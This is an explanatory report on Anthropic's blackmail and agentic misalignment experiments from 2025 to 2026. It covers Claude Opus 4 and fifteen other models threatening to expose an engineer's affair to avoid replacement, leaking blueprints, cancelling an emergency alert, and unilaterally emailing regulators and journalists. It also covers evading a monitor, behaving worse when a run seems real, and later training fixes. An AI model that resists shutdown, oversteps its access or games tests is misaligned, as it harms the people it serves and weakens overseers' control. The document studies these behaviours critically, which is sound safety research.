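# Anthropic's blackmail experiments and the question of real-world cases

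## May 2025: the Claude Opus 4 system card and the whistleblowing posts

In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, AI models working in fictional offices threatened to expose a person's secret to stop that person from shutting them down. Anthropic, an American company that develops the Claude family of language models, released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and reported that the model had often resorted to blackmail in a test of this kind. The engineer, the company, the emails and the affair that the model threatened to reveal were all invented. Researchers, journalists and users have argued ever since about how much people can learn from such a result about AI models in real use.

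A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as an email account or a command line (a window for operating a computer by typing), and lets it act over many steps with little human input. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the developer gives the model before a task begins. A system card is the report that a company publishes with a new model, covering the model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 runs to about 120 pages. Much of the testing in it is red-teaming, a deliberate search for situations in which the model behaves badly. A red-team result shows that a behaviour can occur, but not how often it does.

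The blackmail test was also a simulation, in which every person, company and system was fictional. When the model calls its email tool in such a test, the testers' software returns an invented reply and sends no message. Deployment is actual use of a model, by customers or inside the company that made it. The method's weak point, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that a model may recognise the fiction and act differently from how it would in the real situation. The company ran a classifier (a program that sorts text) over 414 automated test conversations with Opus 4 and found 5 in which the model seemed to notice. This count is low, but it covers only what the model wrote down. Anthropic said it did not yet have the data to tell whether such remarks go with a broader difference between simulated and real settings.

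### The blackmail test

The testers told Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to company emails. The model could work out from the emails that the company would soon take it offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The testers also used the system prompt to tell the model to think about how its actions would affect its goals in the long run. Anthropic does not describe any instruction to blackmail anyone, but in many runs of the scenario Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

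Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs when the emails implied that the new system was more capable and shared the current model's values. This widely quoted figure is evidence against the charitable explanation that the model was only protecting its values from a successor that lacked them. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic gives no figure for it. Earlier Claude models also blackmailed the engineer in a "noticeable fraction" of runs, though less often than Opus 4.

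Many retellings left out how the scenario restricted the model's options. Opus 4, like its predecessors, strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to key decision-makers. To elicit blackmail, the testers closed off those routes and left the model two options, blackmail or acceptance of its replacement. It accepted replacement in at most 16% of runs.

### Anthropic's reading

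In its summary of findings, Anthropic called such extreme actions by the final model "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. The model nearly always described what it was doing and did not try to hide it. Anthropic believed the behaviour did not reflect a tendency present in ordinary contexts.

"Rare" and 84% are compatible only because they describe different things. The 84% is the rate of blackmail within one scenario the testers built. To estimate how often Opus 4 would blackmail people in deployment, one would have to multiply that rate by how often real users put the model in a comparable position, with a threat of replacement, compromising material about the right person, a prompt about long-term goals and no decent way to object. Nobody had measured how often that happened in May 2025. It was probably tiny, but it depends on what people connect agents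 to, which changes over time.

In place of that number, Anthropic had a broad review of the model's behaviour elsewhere. Its staff interviewed the model by hand and with automated tools, and ran honeypots, which are test scenarios that offer a tempting chance to misbehave. They also reviewed the model's conduct during training and its actual use by internal and external pilot users before release. None of this gave them cause to suspect hidden dangerous goals. In a separate exercise, they asked employees to spend at least an hour each looking for surprising behaviour in Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The employees filed over 100 formal issues, none of which raised a major new alignment concern. Anthropic concluded that the exercise gave "some weak assurance" that any remaining blind spots did not involve ordinary use in AI research and development. That wording seems about right, because an AI company's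 own offices are only one of many ordinary contexts, and a short pilot can only turn up things that happen fairly often.

The claim about openness was better supported. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4 were making subtle attempts at self-preservation, some of them should have been clumsy enough to catch, yet staff saw only blatant ones across dozens of task variants and dozens of hours of review. In another test, they told the model to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, a second AI model that watched for trouble. Opus 4 never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, and succeeded in 19% of attempts when the monitor could not. The argument holds for Opus 4, which was bad at hiding things, but loses force as models improve.

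Apollo Research, an outside firm that Anthropic hired to check its work, had tested an earlier version of the model. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived so readily that it advised against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to excessive obedience to harmful system prompts, which it later reduced, and pointed out that most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Apollo's tests were not repeated on the final model. Anthropic instead inferred from similar scenarios of its own that the problem had shrunk to the level of other deployed models.

 

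### The whistleblowing posts

The strongest reaction in May 2025 was to a different finding, which Anthropic listed under "high-agency behavior". Testers put Opus 4 in scenarios where its users were doing something flagrantly wrong, gave it a command line, and included a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly" in the system prompt. In these tests, the model frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement with evidence of the wrongdoing.

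In one published transcript, Opus 4 was managing information for a fictional pharmaceutical company when a simulated user asked a simple, loosely related question. While working on the answer, the model found plans to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before the user could step in, it emailed the FDA and a federal inspector general, copying the securities regulator's whistleblower address and the news organisation ProPublica. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about the card three days after its release, highlighted the part of the system prompt behind the email, which told the model to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even when this conflicted with routine procedures.

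Anthropic wrote that such intervention was "perhaps appropriate in principle" but could misfire if users gave an agent incomplete or misleading information, and it advised caution with such prompts. It also said the behaviour was not new. Among the 414 automated test conversations, a classifier flagged 58 in which Opus 4 took surprising high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted, compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 36 for Sonnet 4. These counts are useful mainly for comparing the models, because Anthropic's staff chose the situations.

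Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, summarised the findings on the social network X on launch day. According to VentureBeat, he wrote in one post that if the model thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial, it would use command-line tools to alert journalists or regulators, shut the user out of the systems involved, or do all of these. The conditions for this behaviour were only in the previous post, where he had warned people to be careful about telling Opus to "be bold" once it had access to real-world tools. Readers who saw only the second post, as a quotation or a screenshot, would not have seen those conditions.

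Bowman first rewrote the post. The blogger thezvi compares the two versions in *Claude 4 You*. The new one opens with an "unusual but not super exotic" style of prompting and unlimited access to tools, and mentions only an attempt to use an email tool. Bowman then deleted the original, explaining that people were pulling it out of context, and added, "This isn't a new Claude feature and it's not possible in normal usage." This last claim went further than the system card. Anthropic had seen similar, somewhat milder actions under subtler prompts, and the card's warning to users about their wording makes little sense if no user could cause the behaviour.

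Bowman had also written in the same thread that the model had so far acted only in clear-cut cases, but that he could see it misfiring if Opus ended up with a "misleadingly pessimistic picture of how it's being used". His example was a user threatening to torture the model's grandmother if it writes buggy code, which is the kind of joke people put in prompts.

### Should a model report its user?

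Many objections echoed Bowman's own worry. Teknium, a co-founder of the AI collective Nous Research who posts under that name, asked why anyone would use a tool that might treat a spicy mayo recipe as dangerous, and what kind of surveillance state people were building. Ben Hyak, co-founder of a startup that monitors AI systems, called the behaviour illegal and vowed never to give the model access to his computer. VentureBeat, which quoted both, added the questions a business customer would ask: what the model would count as egregiously immoral, and whether it would share private data with the authorities without permission. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, objected on principle. He argued that companies may have a legal duty to report some users, but that an AI should never do so by itself, because states could use such systems to control people.

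Some of the anger rested on the mistaken belief that Anthropic had designed the behaviour. VentureBeat's article at first called it a "feature". The outlet later corrected this, though the word remained in a passage about Hyak's criticism. Austen Allred, a startup founder who had asked Anthropic's team in capital letters whether they had lost their minds, later conceded that the behaviour was probably unintended. He blamed an excessive focus on safety in Anthropic's training and doubted that OpenAI's models would behave this way without a lot of work. The developer Theo Browne tested this and reported after fifteen minutes that OpenAI's o4-mini had done the same.

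Browne then built a test called SnitchBench, which gives models incriminating company documents and an email tool. Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, reported the results for the version that used the card's "act boldly" wording. Across all models, the government was contacted in 77.8% of runs. Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2 Flash and xAI's Grok-3-mini contacted it in every run, and o4-mini did so in just over a quarter. Opus 4 also contacted the media in 80% of runs, more than any other model. Willison thought the exercise amounted to play-acting, since a capable model will send the email if it is told to follow its conscience, shown a crime and given an email tool. That explains much of the behavior and rules out Anthropic's training as the only cause. But the prompt named no regulator or newspaper, and the models differed in whom they chose to contact. When Willison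 ran a version of the test himself, o4-mini wrote only to the company's own compliance and legal staff, while Opus 4 wrote to the FDA.

Whistleblowing and blackmail have opposite motives, as far as one can infer a motive from a model's output. In the blackmail runs, the model offered to keep a private secret in exchange for its own continued operation. In the email to the FDA, it disclosed the wrongdoing outright to protect patients, and neither gained nor asked for anything in return. For the employer, though, the two cases are similar. In both, the model relied on documents it could not check, used information the employer had entrusted to it, and took a serious step against the employer's wishes without asking anyone. An AI agent with good intentions can still harm someone by wrongly accusing them of fraud.

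The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a July 2026 simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem, and a fictional version of Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, looked at the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on how to blow the whistle. Many people would approve of that, but the lead researcher said the findings still exposed serious gaps in control and accountability.

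The blogger Scott Alexander argued for letting models report wrongdoing. If AI is going to replace human employees, he asked, does anyone want a workforce that will never report a crime, whatever its orders? Part of what restrains companies and governments today is that some of the people they depend on might refuse orders or talk. thezvi agreed about refusal but distinguished it from acting against the user, as an employee can decline an unlawful order and leave without turning on the employer. He sided with those who want current models, at least, never to go to the press or the authorities unprompted. The disagreement is largely about error rates. Alexander's argument depends on a model being able to tell fraud from a misleading folder of documents, and nobody had shown that Opus 4 could.

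### The press, and the case for disclosure

News coverage varied in how much of the blackmail test's set-up it described. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and explained that it left the model only two real options. The headline of Shibu (2025), *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, presented a rate from one scenario as a prediction about the reader. In *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), Axios reported questioning the company's executives about the findings at the launch event. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's safety work, said "we ended up in a really good spot" and that such behaviour justified robust testing. Amodei said that testing would no longer be enough once models became powerful enough to threaten humanity, but that they had not reached that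 point yet.

Several researchers, including some critics of the AI industry, worried more about the reaction than about the findings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, argued that Anthropic had voluntarily looked for these results and published them, so punishing it would teach companies to stop looking. He said people alarmed by the results should ask why OpenAI had reported nothing similar, or press lawmakers for independent observers whose reports no company could block. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a competitor, said the disclosures helped researchers at other companies make their own models safer. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, thought companies were likely to stop disclosing such findings and noted that disclosure was already patchy. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card,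 and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model. Ladish defended Anthropic for reporting the behaviour but said one could fairly argue that it should not have released Opus 4.

An exchange that thezvi reproduced was about whether the blackmail would occur in ordinary use. Drake Thomas wrote that it seemed to happen only when the model had no other way to plead for its existence, and did not expect it to come up day to day. Cate Hall worried that people would go from "well, it hasn't immediately blackmailed me" to concluding that the matter is unimportant. Thomas then added that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was already prone to blackmail in such tests but did not seem to blackmail anyone in practice, so the trigger must lie some way outside normal use. This inference is sound for how people used Sonnet 3.7 that spring, mostly without giving it both access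 to a company's email and a reason to fear replacement. It is weaker for agents with wider access. The behaviour was also not limited to Claude. The researcher Aengus Lynch posted in the same days that he and his colleagues had found blackmail "across all frontier models", and in June, as Willison noted, Anthropic published tests of sixteen of them.

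## June 2025: the sixteen-model study and the statement that no real cases were known

Anthropic titled the study *Agentic Misalignment*, its term for a model independently choosing a harmful action against the organisation it works for, to serve a goal or to avoid replacement. The sixteen models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. The researchers varied the blackmail scenario piece by piece to find out what triggered the blackmail. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such case in real use. Both its defenders and its critics have since relied on that statement.

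### The design

The work began with a demonstration in which Claude Sonnet 3.6, an earlier model, operated a computer desktop and read the email of a fictional company called Summit Bridge. It played "Alex", an email agent that could send messages without anyone's approval and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. As in the May test, the emails revealed that the model would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In this version, the executive was Kyle Johnson, and the new system had a more global focus. The model sent Johnson a message that hinted at the affair and gave him seven minutes to reconsider the replacement.

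Working through a desktop was too slow for hundreds of experiments, so the researchers put the instructions and emails into a text prompt. They ran each model 100 times in each condition. Claude Sonnet 3.7, using simple text-matching rules as an aid, then classified the results as harmful or not.

The researchers varied two possible causes, a threat of replacement and a conflict of goals. The emails said either that the company would replace the model later that day or, very clearly, that it would not. In most runs with a goal conflict, the system prompt gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, and the emails showed the company moving away from it. In runs without a conflict, the model had no assigned goal, and any replacement performed better but had the same priorities. The control condition had neither a threat nor a conflict.

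The rest of the scenario pushed the models towards harm. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that any successor would agree with him. Anthropic wanted all misbehaviour to take one form, which made it easier to count and compare across models.

The researchers also kept revising the prompts to raise the rate of harm in two models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4. Aengus Lynch, the outside researcher who had announced the finding in May, wrote of "iterating hundreds of prompts" in a thread that thezvi reproduced in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. The high rates for those two models are therefore partly a result of this tuning. Nobody had tuned the prompts to the models from other companies, so their results are better evidence that the behaviour is widespread, a point to which thezvi gave a lot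 of weight. Tuning the prompts to those models might have raised their rates further.

### What the models did

These are Anthropic's results for eleven of the sixteen models, as percentages of 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail, threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, threat alone | Leak, goal conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
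| GPT-4.1 | 80 | about 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | about 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | about 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0 | about 0 | 44 |

With both causes present, twelve of the sixteen models blackmailed Johnson in more than half of their runs, and the other four did so in 15% or fewer. Some coverage missed the low rates, probably because the chart at the top of Anthropic's post showed only five models, all at 79% or above. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gave DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an essay defending the study, put every model above 80%.

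When Anthropic removed the goal conflict, models that had blackmailed at similar rates diverged. Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs, close to the 84% in the May system card, while GPT-4.1 fell from 80% to about zero. In some runs, the models' written reasoning included doubts about whether the replacement really had the same priorities. In others, it went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical." Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from a mixture of a drive for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up, but could not tell how much each contributed.

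In the leaking test, the model worked for a military contractor and received a request for secret blueprints from someone claiming to represent a rival firm that shared its goal. The emails guaranteed that the company would not replace or restrict the model, and made clear that a leak would gain it no influence there. Every model leaked in some runs, but the ranking differed from the blackmail test. Qwen3-235B, which had hardly ever blackmailed, leaked in 76% of runs, so a model's blackmail score is a poor guide to how far a company could trust it with secrets. Across eight assigned goals, Opus 4's leak rate ranged from 2%, when its instructions put ethical principles first, to 84%, when they favoured individual autonomy.

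In the control condition, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked information once. This is probably the study's best-supported result. Finding a secret was not enough to make the models resort to blackmail, so within these scenarios the threat and the conflict were causes of the harm.

Direct prohibitions reduced blackmail and leaking but did not stop them. The researchers added three lines to the system prompt, one of which told the model not to use personal affairs as leverage. With both causes present, Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its leak rate from 96% to 75%. Benjamin Wright, who co-wrote the study at Anthropic, told VentureBeat that this was "a failure of model training". He stressed that the tests had left out other safeguards, such as a person or a second program checking what the agent did.

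In another scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", seven of the ten models it reported on cancelled an emergency alert in most runs, leaving the executive to die in an overheated server room.

### When the model called the situation real

To see whether Opus 4 behaved differently when it thought it was being tested, the researchers used the system prompt to tell it to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before going on. Over 500 runs, the model wrote that the situation was real in 21.4%, that it was a test in 64.8%, and took no position in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real (about 59 of 107) and 6.5% of those it called a test (about 21 of 324).

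Lynch wrote in his thread that models "seem to behave worse when they think nobody's watching". Anthropic was more cautious, saying that its tests might understate how badly models would act in more realistic settings, but that it could not be sure because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produces its actions.

There are two other reasons for caution. First, the model itself sorted the runs into "real" and "test" as it wrote, rather than the researchers assigning them at random. If its reasoning happened to start in an alarmed tone, it might go on both to call the situation real and to threaten Johnson, without one causing the other. Second, adding the question greatly changed the model's behaviour. Even if Opus 4 had blackmailed in all 69 runs where it took no position, its overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with 86% or more without the question.

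The most important limitation is that all 500 runs were simulations built on the same dilemma. The comparison is between two things the model wrote about invented emails, and the model never read real ones. Real emails would contain different clues and usually leave the model other ways to resolve the dilemma. Randomly varying the signs of a test while keeping the dilemma the same would give a better idea of whether suspicion changes the behaviour, but it still would not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

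### No known cases

Anthropic made its statement about real use twice, in slightly different words. In the highlights at the top of the post, it wrote: "We have not seen evidence of agentic misalignment in real deployments." In the introduction, it wrote that it was "not aware of instances of this type of agentic misalignment in real-world deployments". The second statement explicitly covers other companies' models as well as Anthropic's own, but only for "this type" of behaviour.

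Both sentences are about what Anthropic knew. The body of the study describes no search of customer conversations, incident reports or other deployment records, and it doesn't explain how Anthropic would have heard of a case at a competitor. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic knew of no real cases, which is a weaker claim than that none had occurred.

Anthropic said it was looking for risks now "to provide early warning of the potential for future harm" and to develop remedies before the harm occurred. It thought it unlikely that any of its exact scenarios would happen in real life, but considered them all possible. It expected agents to face similar situations more often as companies used agents more widely.

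A high rate of harm in tests is consistent with no known real cases, for the same reason that 84% was consistent with "rare" in May. The expected number of known cases is the product of four numbers: how many sessions people run, how often a session contains such a dilemma, how often the model then does harm, and how often someone notices and reports it. To use invented figures, if people run 100 million agent sessions and one in 10 million contains such a dilemma, there are 10 dilemmas. If the model does harm in half of them and one in ten of those harmful acts comes to light, the expected number of known cases is 0.5. If cases arise independently, the chance of there being no known cases is then about 61%.

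If the dilemma were a thousand times more common and everything else stayed the same, there would be 5,000 harmful acts and about 500 known cases, which the industry could hardly have missed. The absence of known cases therefore limits the product of the four numbers, but not any one of them individually. If the dilemma were ten times more common than in the first example and people noticed one harmful act in a hundred, there would be 50 harmful acts instead of 5, but the expected number of known cases would still be 0.5.

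The chance that anyone notices a case probably also depends on the kind of harm. Blackmail only works if the victim reads the threat, but a victim with a secret has a reason not to report it. A company might never find out about a leak to a competitor.

Lynch attributed the lack of cases to agents having few opportunities. Many could read emails but not send them, or needed a person's approval before acting. He told VentureBeat that such "permission barriers" largely kept existing systems from doing what the models had done in the tests. If he was right, the early-warning argument is reasonable, because companies could remove those barriers without changing the models, though it assumes that models would keep behaving the same way once they had more access.

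### Objections to the study

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made the most detailed criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects caused great excitement until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed the recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues argued that the blackmail researchers had likewise built a scenario that encouraged the behaviour they reported. In their view, the study showed that models can produce harmful actions, but "tells us relatively little about their propensity to do so", since nobody knew what the models would have done in a less contrived situation.

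Anthropic had conceded much of this. It wrote that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer other options, which make a model more likely to find another way. The study did not measure how the sixteen models would act in the same dilemma if a sympathetic board member were available to answer an email. The May system card suggests that Opus 4 would usually have written to that person.

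David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, went further in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times and that blackmail was "really the only logical result". His point about revision is fair and matches Lynch's account. But a model could always accept its replacement, and GPT-4o did not resort to blackmail in 85 of 100 runs with the same prompt. Sacks also said that a year had passed without any examples "in the wild". However, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites a real incident in which an agent published an attack on a software maintainer to make him reverse a decision.

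Anthropic acknowledged that its prompts placed many important facts right next to each other, which might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the rule of drama that a gun shown on stage must later go off. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and in a story, an affair revealed just before a shutdown would matter to the plot. The blogger nostalgebraist, who writes about language models, called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious". thezvi reports this criticism and the reply from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who agreed that the settings were unrealistic. Hubinger said the purpose was to prove that situations in which models resort to blackmail exist at all, and that Anthropic does not want Claude to blackmail people even in an implausible situation.

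nostalgebraist then rewrote the scenario to make it more realistic, and was surprised by the result. Opus 4 "still very often misbehaves strategically to preserve itself", he wrote, although blackmail itself turned up in only one of 30 runs. Much seemed to depend on one phrase in the system prompt, which asked the model to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals. When he removed it from one of his versions, the self-preserving behaviour disappeared. In the original scenario, according to Lynch, the behaviour persisted without it. Both findings can be right, since the original applied more pressure in other ways. For a business, the worrying part is how ordinary the phrase looks. Someone could easily put it in a real prompt without meaning anything by it.

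Anthropic's later explanation gave the story objection some support. The Next Web (2026) reported that by May 2026, Anthropic's researchers believed the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

Other critics objected to the language of the study. Anthropic wrote that the models "calculated" that harm was the best path and "understood the ethical implications". Summerfield and colleagues replied that a model can take on many roles, like an actor. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly does not show what he himself wants or how he will behave off stage. The journalist Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, described the results as "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile".

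Anthropic can be criticized for treating models' written reasoning inconsistently. In discussing whether Opus 4 believed it was in a test, it warned that such reasoning may not show what drives a model, yet it relied on the same kind of text with much less caution to argue that the models had acted deliberately. The practical risk does not depend on what the reasoning shows, because a real person would receive a threat sent by an agent connected to a real email account, even if the agent was playing a part.

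Some critics also worry that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a survey experiment with 815 people in the United States. Such language had little or no immediate effect on readers' views, but articles about the dangers of AI did change them. If that holds more widely, the blackmail story itself probably alarmed people more than Anthropic's wording did.

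Sacks called the study "irresponsible" and said its makers wanted a headline. In October 2025, Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, had already reported his broader charge that the company was using fear to capture its regulators. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called that attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Neither the charge nor Clark's reply was about the blackmail tests. An unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". Willison (2026) republished the quotation.

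So persuasion was at least one of the aims, which may help to explain why a chart of five high-scoring models came first. Summerfield and colleagues made a milder point that does not assume bad faith. They argued that researchers who are sincerely worried about AI, and who mostly know one another, may read too much into alarming results. These criticisms do not make the measured rates wrong. Anthropic published its code so that others could repeat the tests, and outsiders have since done similar work. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 study of 22 models, found that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have greatly reduced the behaviour in their latest models.

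## Late 2025 to mid-2026: why the models blackmailed and what a zero score shows

In May 2026, Anthropic explained what it thought had caused the blackmail and how it had changed its training in response. The explanation depends on the two main stages of training. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people. During post-training, its developer teaches it to play a helpful assistant, in Anthropic's case a character called Claude.

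*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes of the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded harmful acts, training in other skills might have had a bad side effect, or a gap in post-training might have left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. The paper concludes that the gap was largely to blame. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats with a user, without tools. That had been enough for chatbots, but it hardly prepared a model to work alone in a company's inbox. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

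### The evidence for a gap

Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for general readers, which reports that researchers ran a scaled-down version of post-training on a smaller model. The rate of harmful behaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off. If post-training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. But the run focused on safety data, so it is weaker evidence against blackmail being a side effect of training in other skills.

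Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that safety training had attached good conduct to the character of Claude, and that the model partly lost it when playing another role. They measured this in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, not in the blackmail test, and the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude. But the model had played "Alex" in the 2025 blackmail demonstration, so the role may well have had the same effect there. Even the later Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked about its own beliefs and about Claude's.

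A third result fits the idea of a gap in training for agents. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat exercises, the model's behaviour in the honeypots improved somewhat faster, even though it never needed to use the tools.

It is less clear where the model's expectations about AI came from. Kutasov and colleagues say science fiction is "most likely" the source, and they reduced misbehaviour by training a model on new stories about well-behaved AIs. But this does not show that stories about badly behaved AIs caused the problem. Testing that directly would require pretraining a model without those stories, which would be expensive.

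### Teaching reasons

Anthropic first tried training the model on situations like the test. The researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios that tempted an AI to cause harm in pursuit of its goals, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which it resisted. They tested it on three honeypots: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of harm fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every training example showed the right behaviour in a very similar situation.

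They then kept the good conduct in the examples and improved the reasons given for it. While generating the new examples, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. The new examples contained more reasoning about ethics, and the rate on the same three honeypots fell to about 3%. With a larger set of 85 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the rate fell to about 1%.

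Just 3 million tokens of a very different kind of data worked equally well. In these conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the AI had no tools and nothing at stake. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

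Another set of experiments measured blackmail alone, so its figures are not comparable with those above. The researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs, using the same method as in pretraining. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In many of the stories, a character simply stayed calm and set sensible boundaries during a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether this emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have been enough.

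### The perfect scores

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test, meaning it never blackmails anyone. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* was more guarded at the time, describing almost perfect behaviour with "only a handful of edge cases". Anthropic did not publish the full results because the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and the company did not trust the results as a guide to real situations. The two accounts may be compatible, as the earlier one also covered attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes.

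Claude Sonnet 4.5 had come close to zero a month earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 prompts. Those prompts were variations on a small number of scenarios, so the large sample gives a precise rate for those scenarios but little information about others.

Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios built like the test, which it did with no other released model. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training lowers the measured rate without improving behaviour in a broader automated audit, and so makes the remaining misalignment harder to find. Something like this seems to have happened with Sonnet 4.5. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 did.

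Later models did not have this practice, but they may have read about the test. The blackmail study was widely discussed from June 2025 on, so a model trained on text from that period could have seen the scenario, the criticism and the expected answer. Kutasov and colleagues can rule this out for Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic pretrained both before it published the study. They do not rule it out for the models that followed.

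For this reason, the experiment with ethical advice is better evidence of a real improvement than any of the perfect scores. That version of Sonnet 4 could not have seen descriptions of the test in its training data and was not trained on similar scenarios, yet its rate was about as low as that of a version trained extensively on them, and it did better in the broader audit. Anthropic still acknowledges that its audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic on its own.

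### Models that notice the test

Even a model with no prior information about a test may detect that a scenario looks artificial. Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of Anthropic's automated audit conversations, and Haiku 4.5 in 9%. The UK AI Security Institute found mentions of being in a test in 16.6% of its scenarios with Sonnet 4.5, compared with 3.5% with Sonnet 4. In its own scenarios, Apollo Research found unambiguous mentions in 58% of cases with Sonnet 4.5, compared with 22% with Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5 deceived less partly because it recognized that it was being tested.

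Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* says the model "appeared to learn" this during training. But when the institute directly asked Sonnet 4.5 to tell tests from real use, it did no better than its predecessors. Anthropic suspects that the ability was there early in post-training and that later training made the model attend to it more.

To find out whether this mattered, Anthropic's researchers identified patterns in the model's internal activity associated with ideas such as fiction and fakery, and suppressed them without changing the prompt. This is a stronger method than the June 2025 comparison, in which Opus 4 itself sorted the runs into real ones and tests. On 100 artificial honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 normally did no harm and mentioned a test more than 80% of the time. Suppressing some of the patterns raised the rate of harmful actions to as much as 8–9%, while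 suppressing others had no effect. Interfering with random patterns produced no harmful actions, so disturbing the model's activity was not enough by itself to cause harm.

Without any interference, Sonnet 4 did harm in about 11% of the same honeypots. In the financial crime scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 behaved well regardless of what the researchers suppressed. Awareness of the test therefore seems to explain part of the improvement in some scenarios but none in others.

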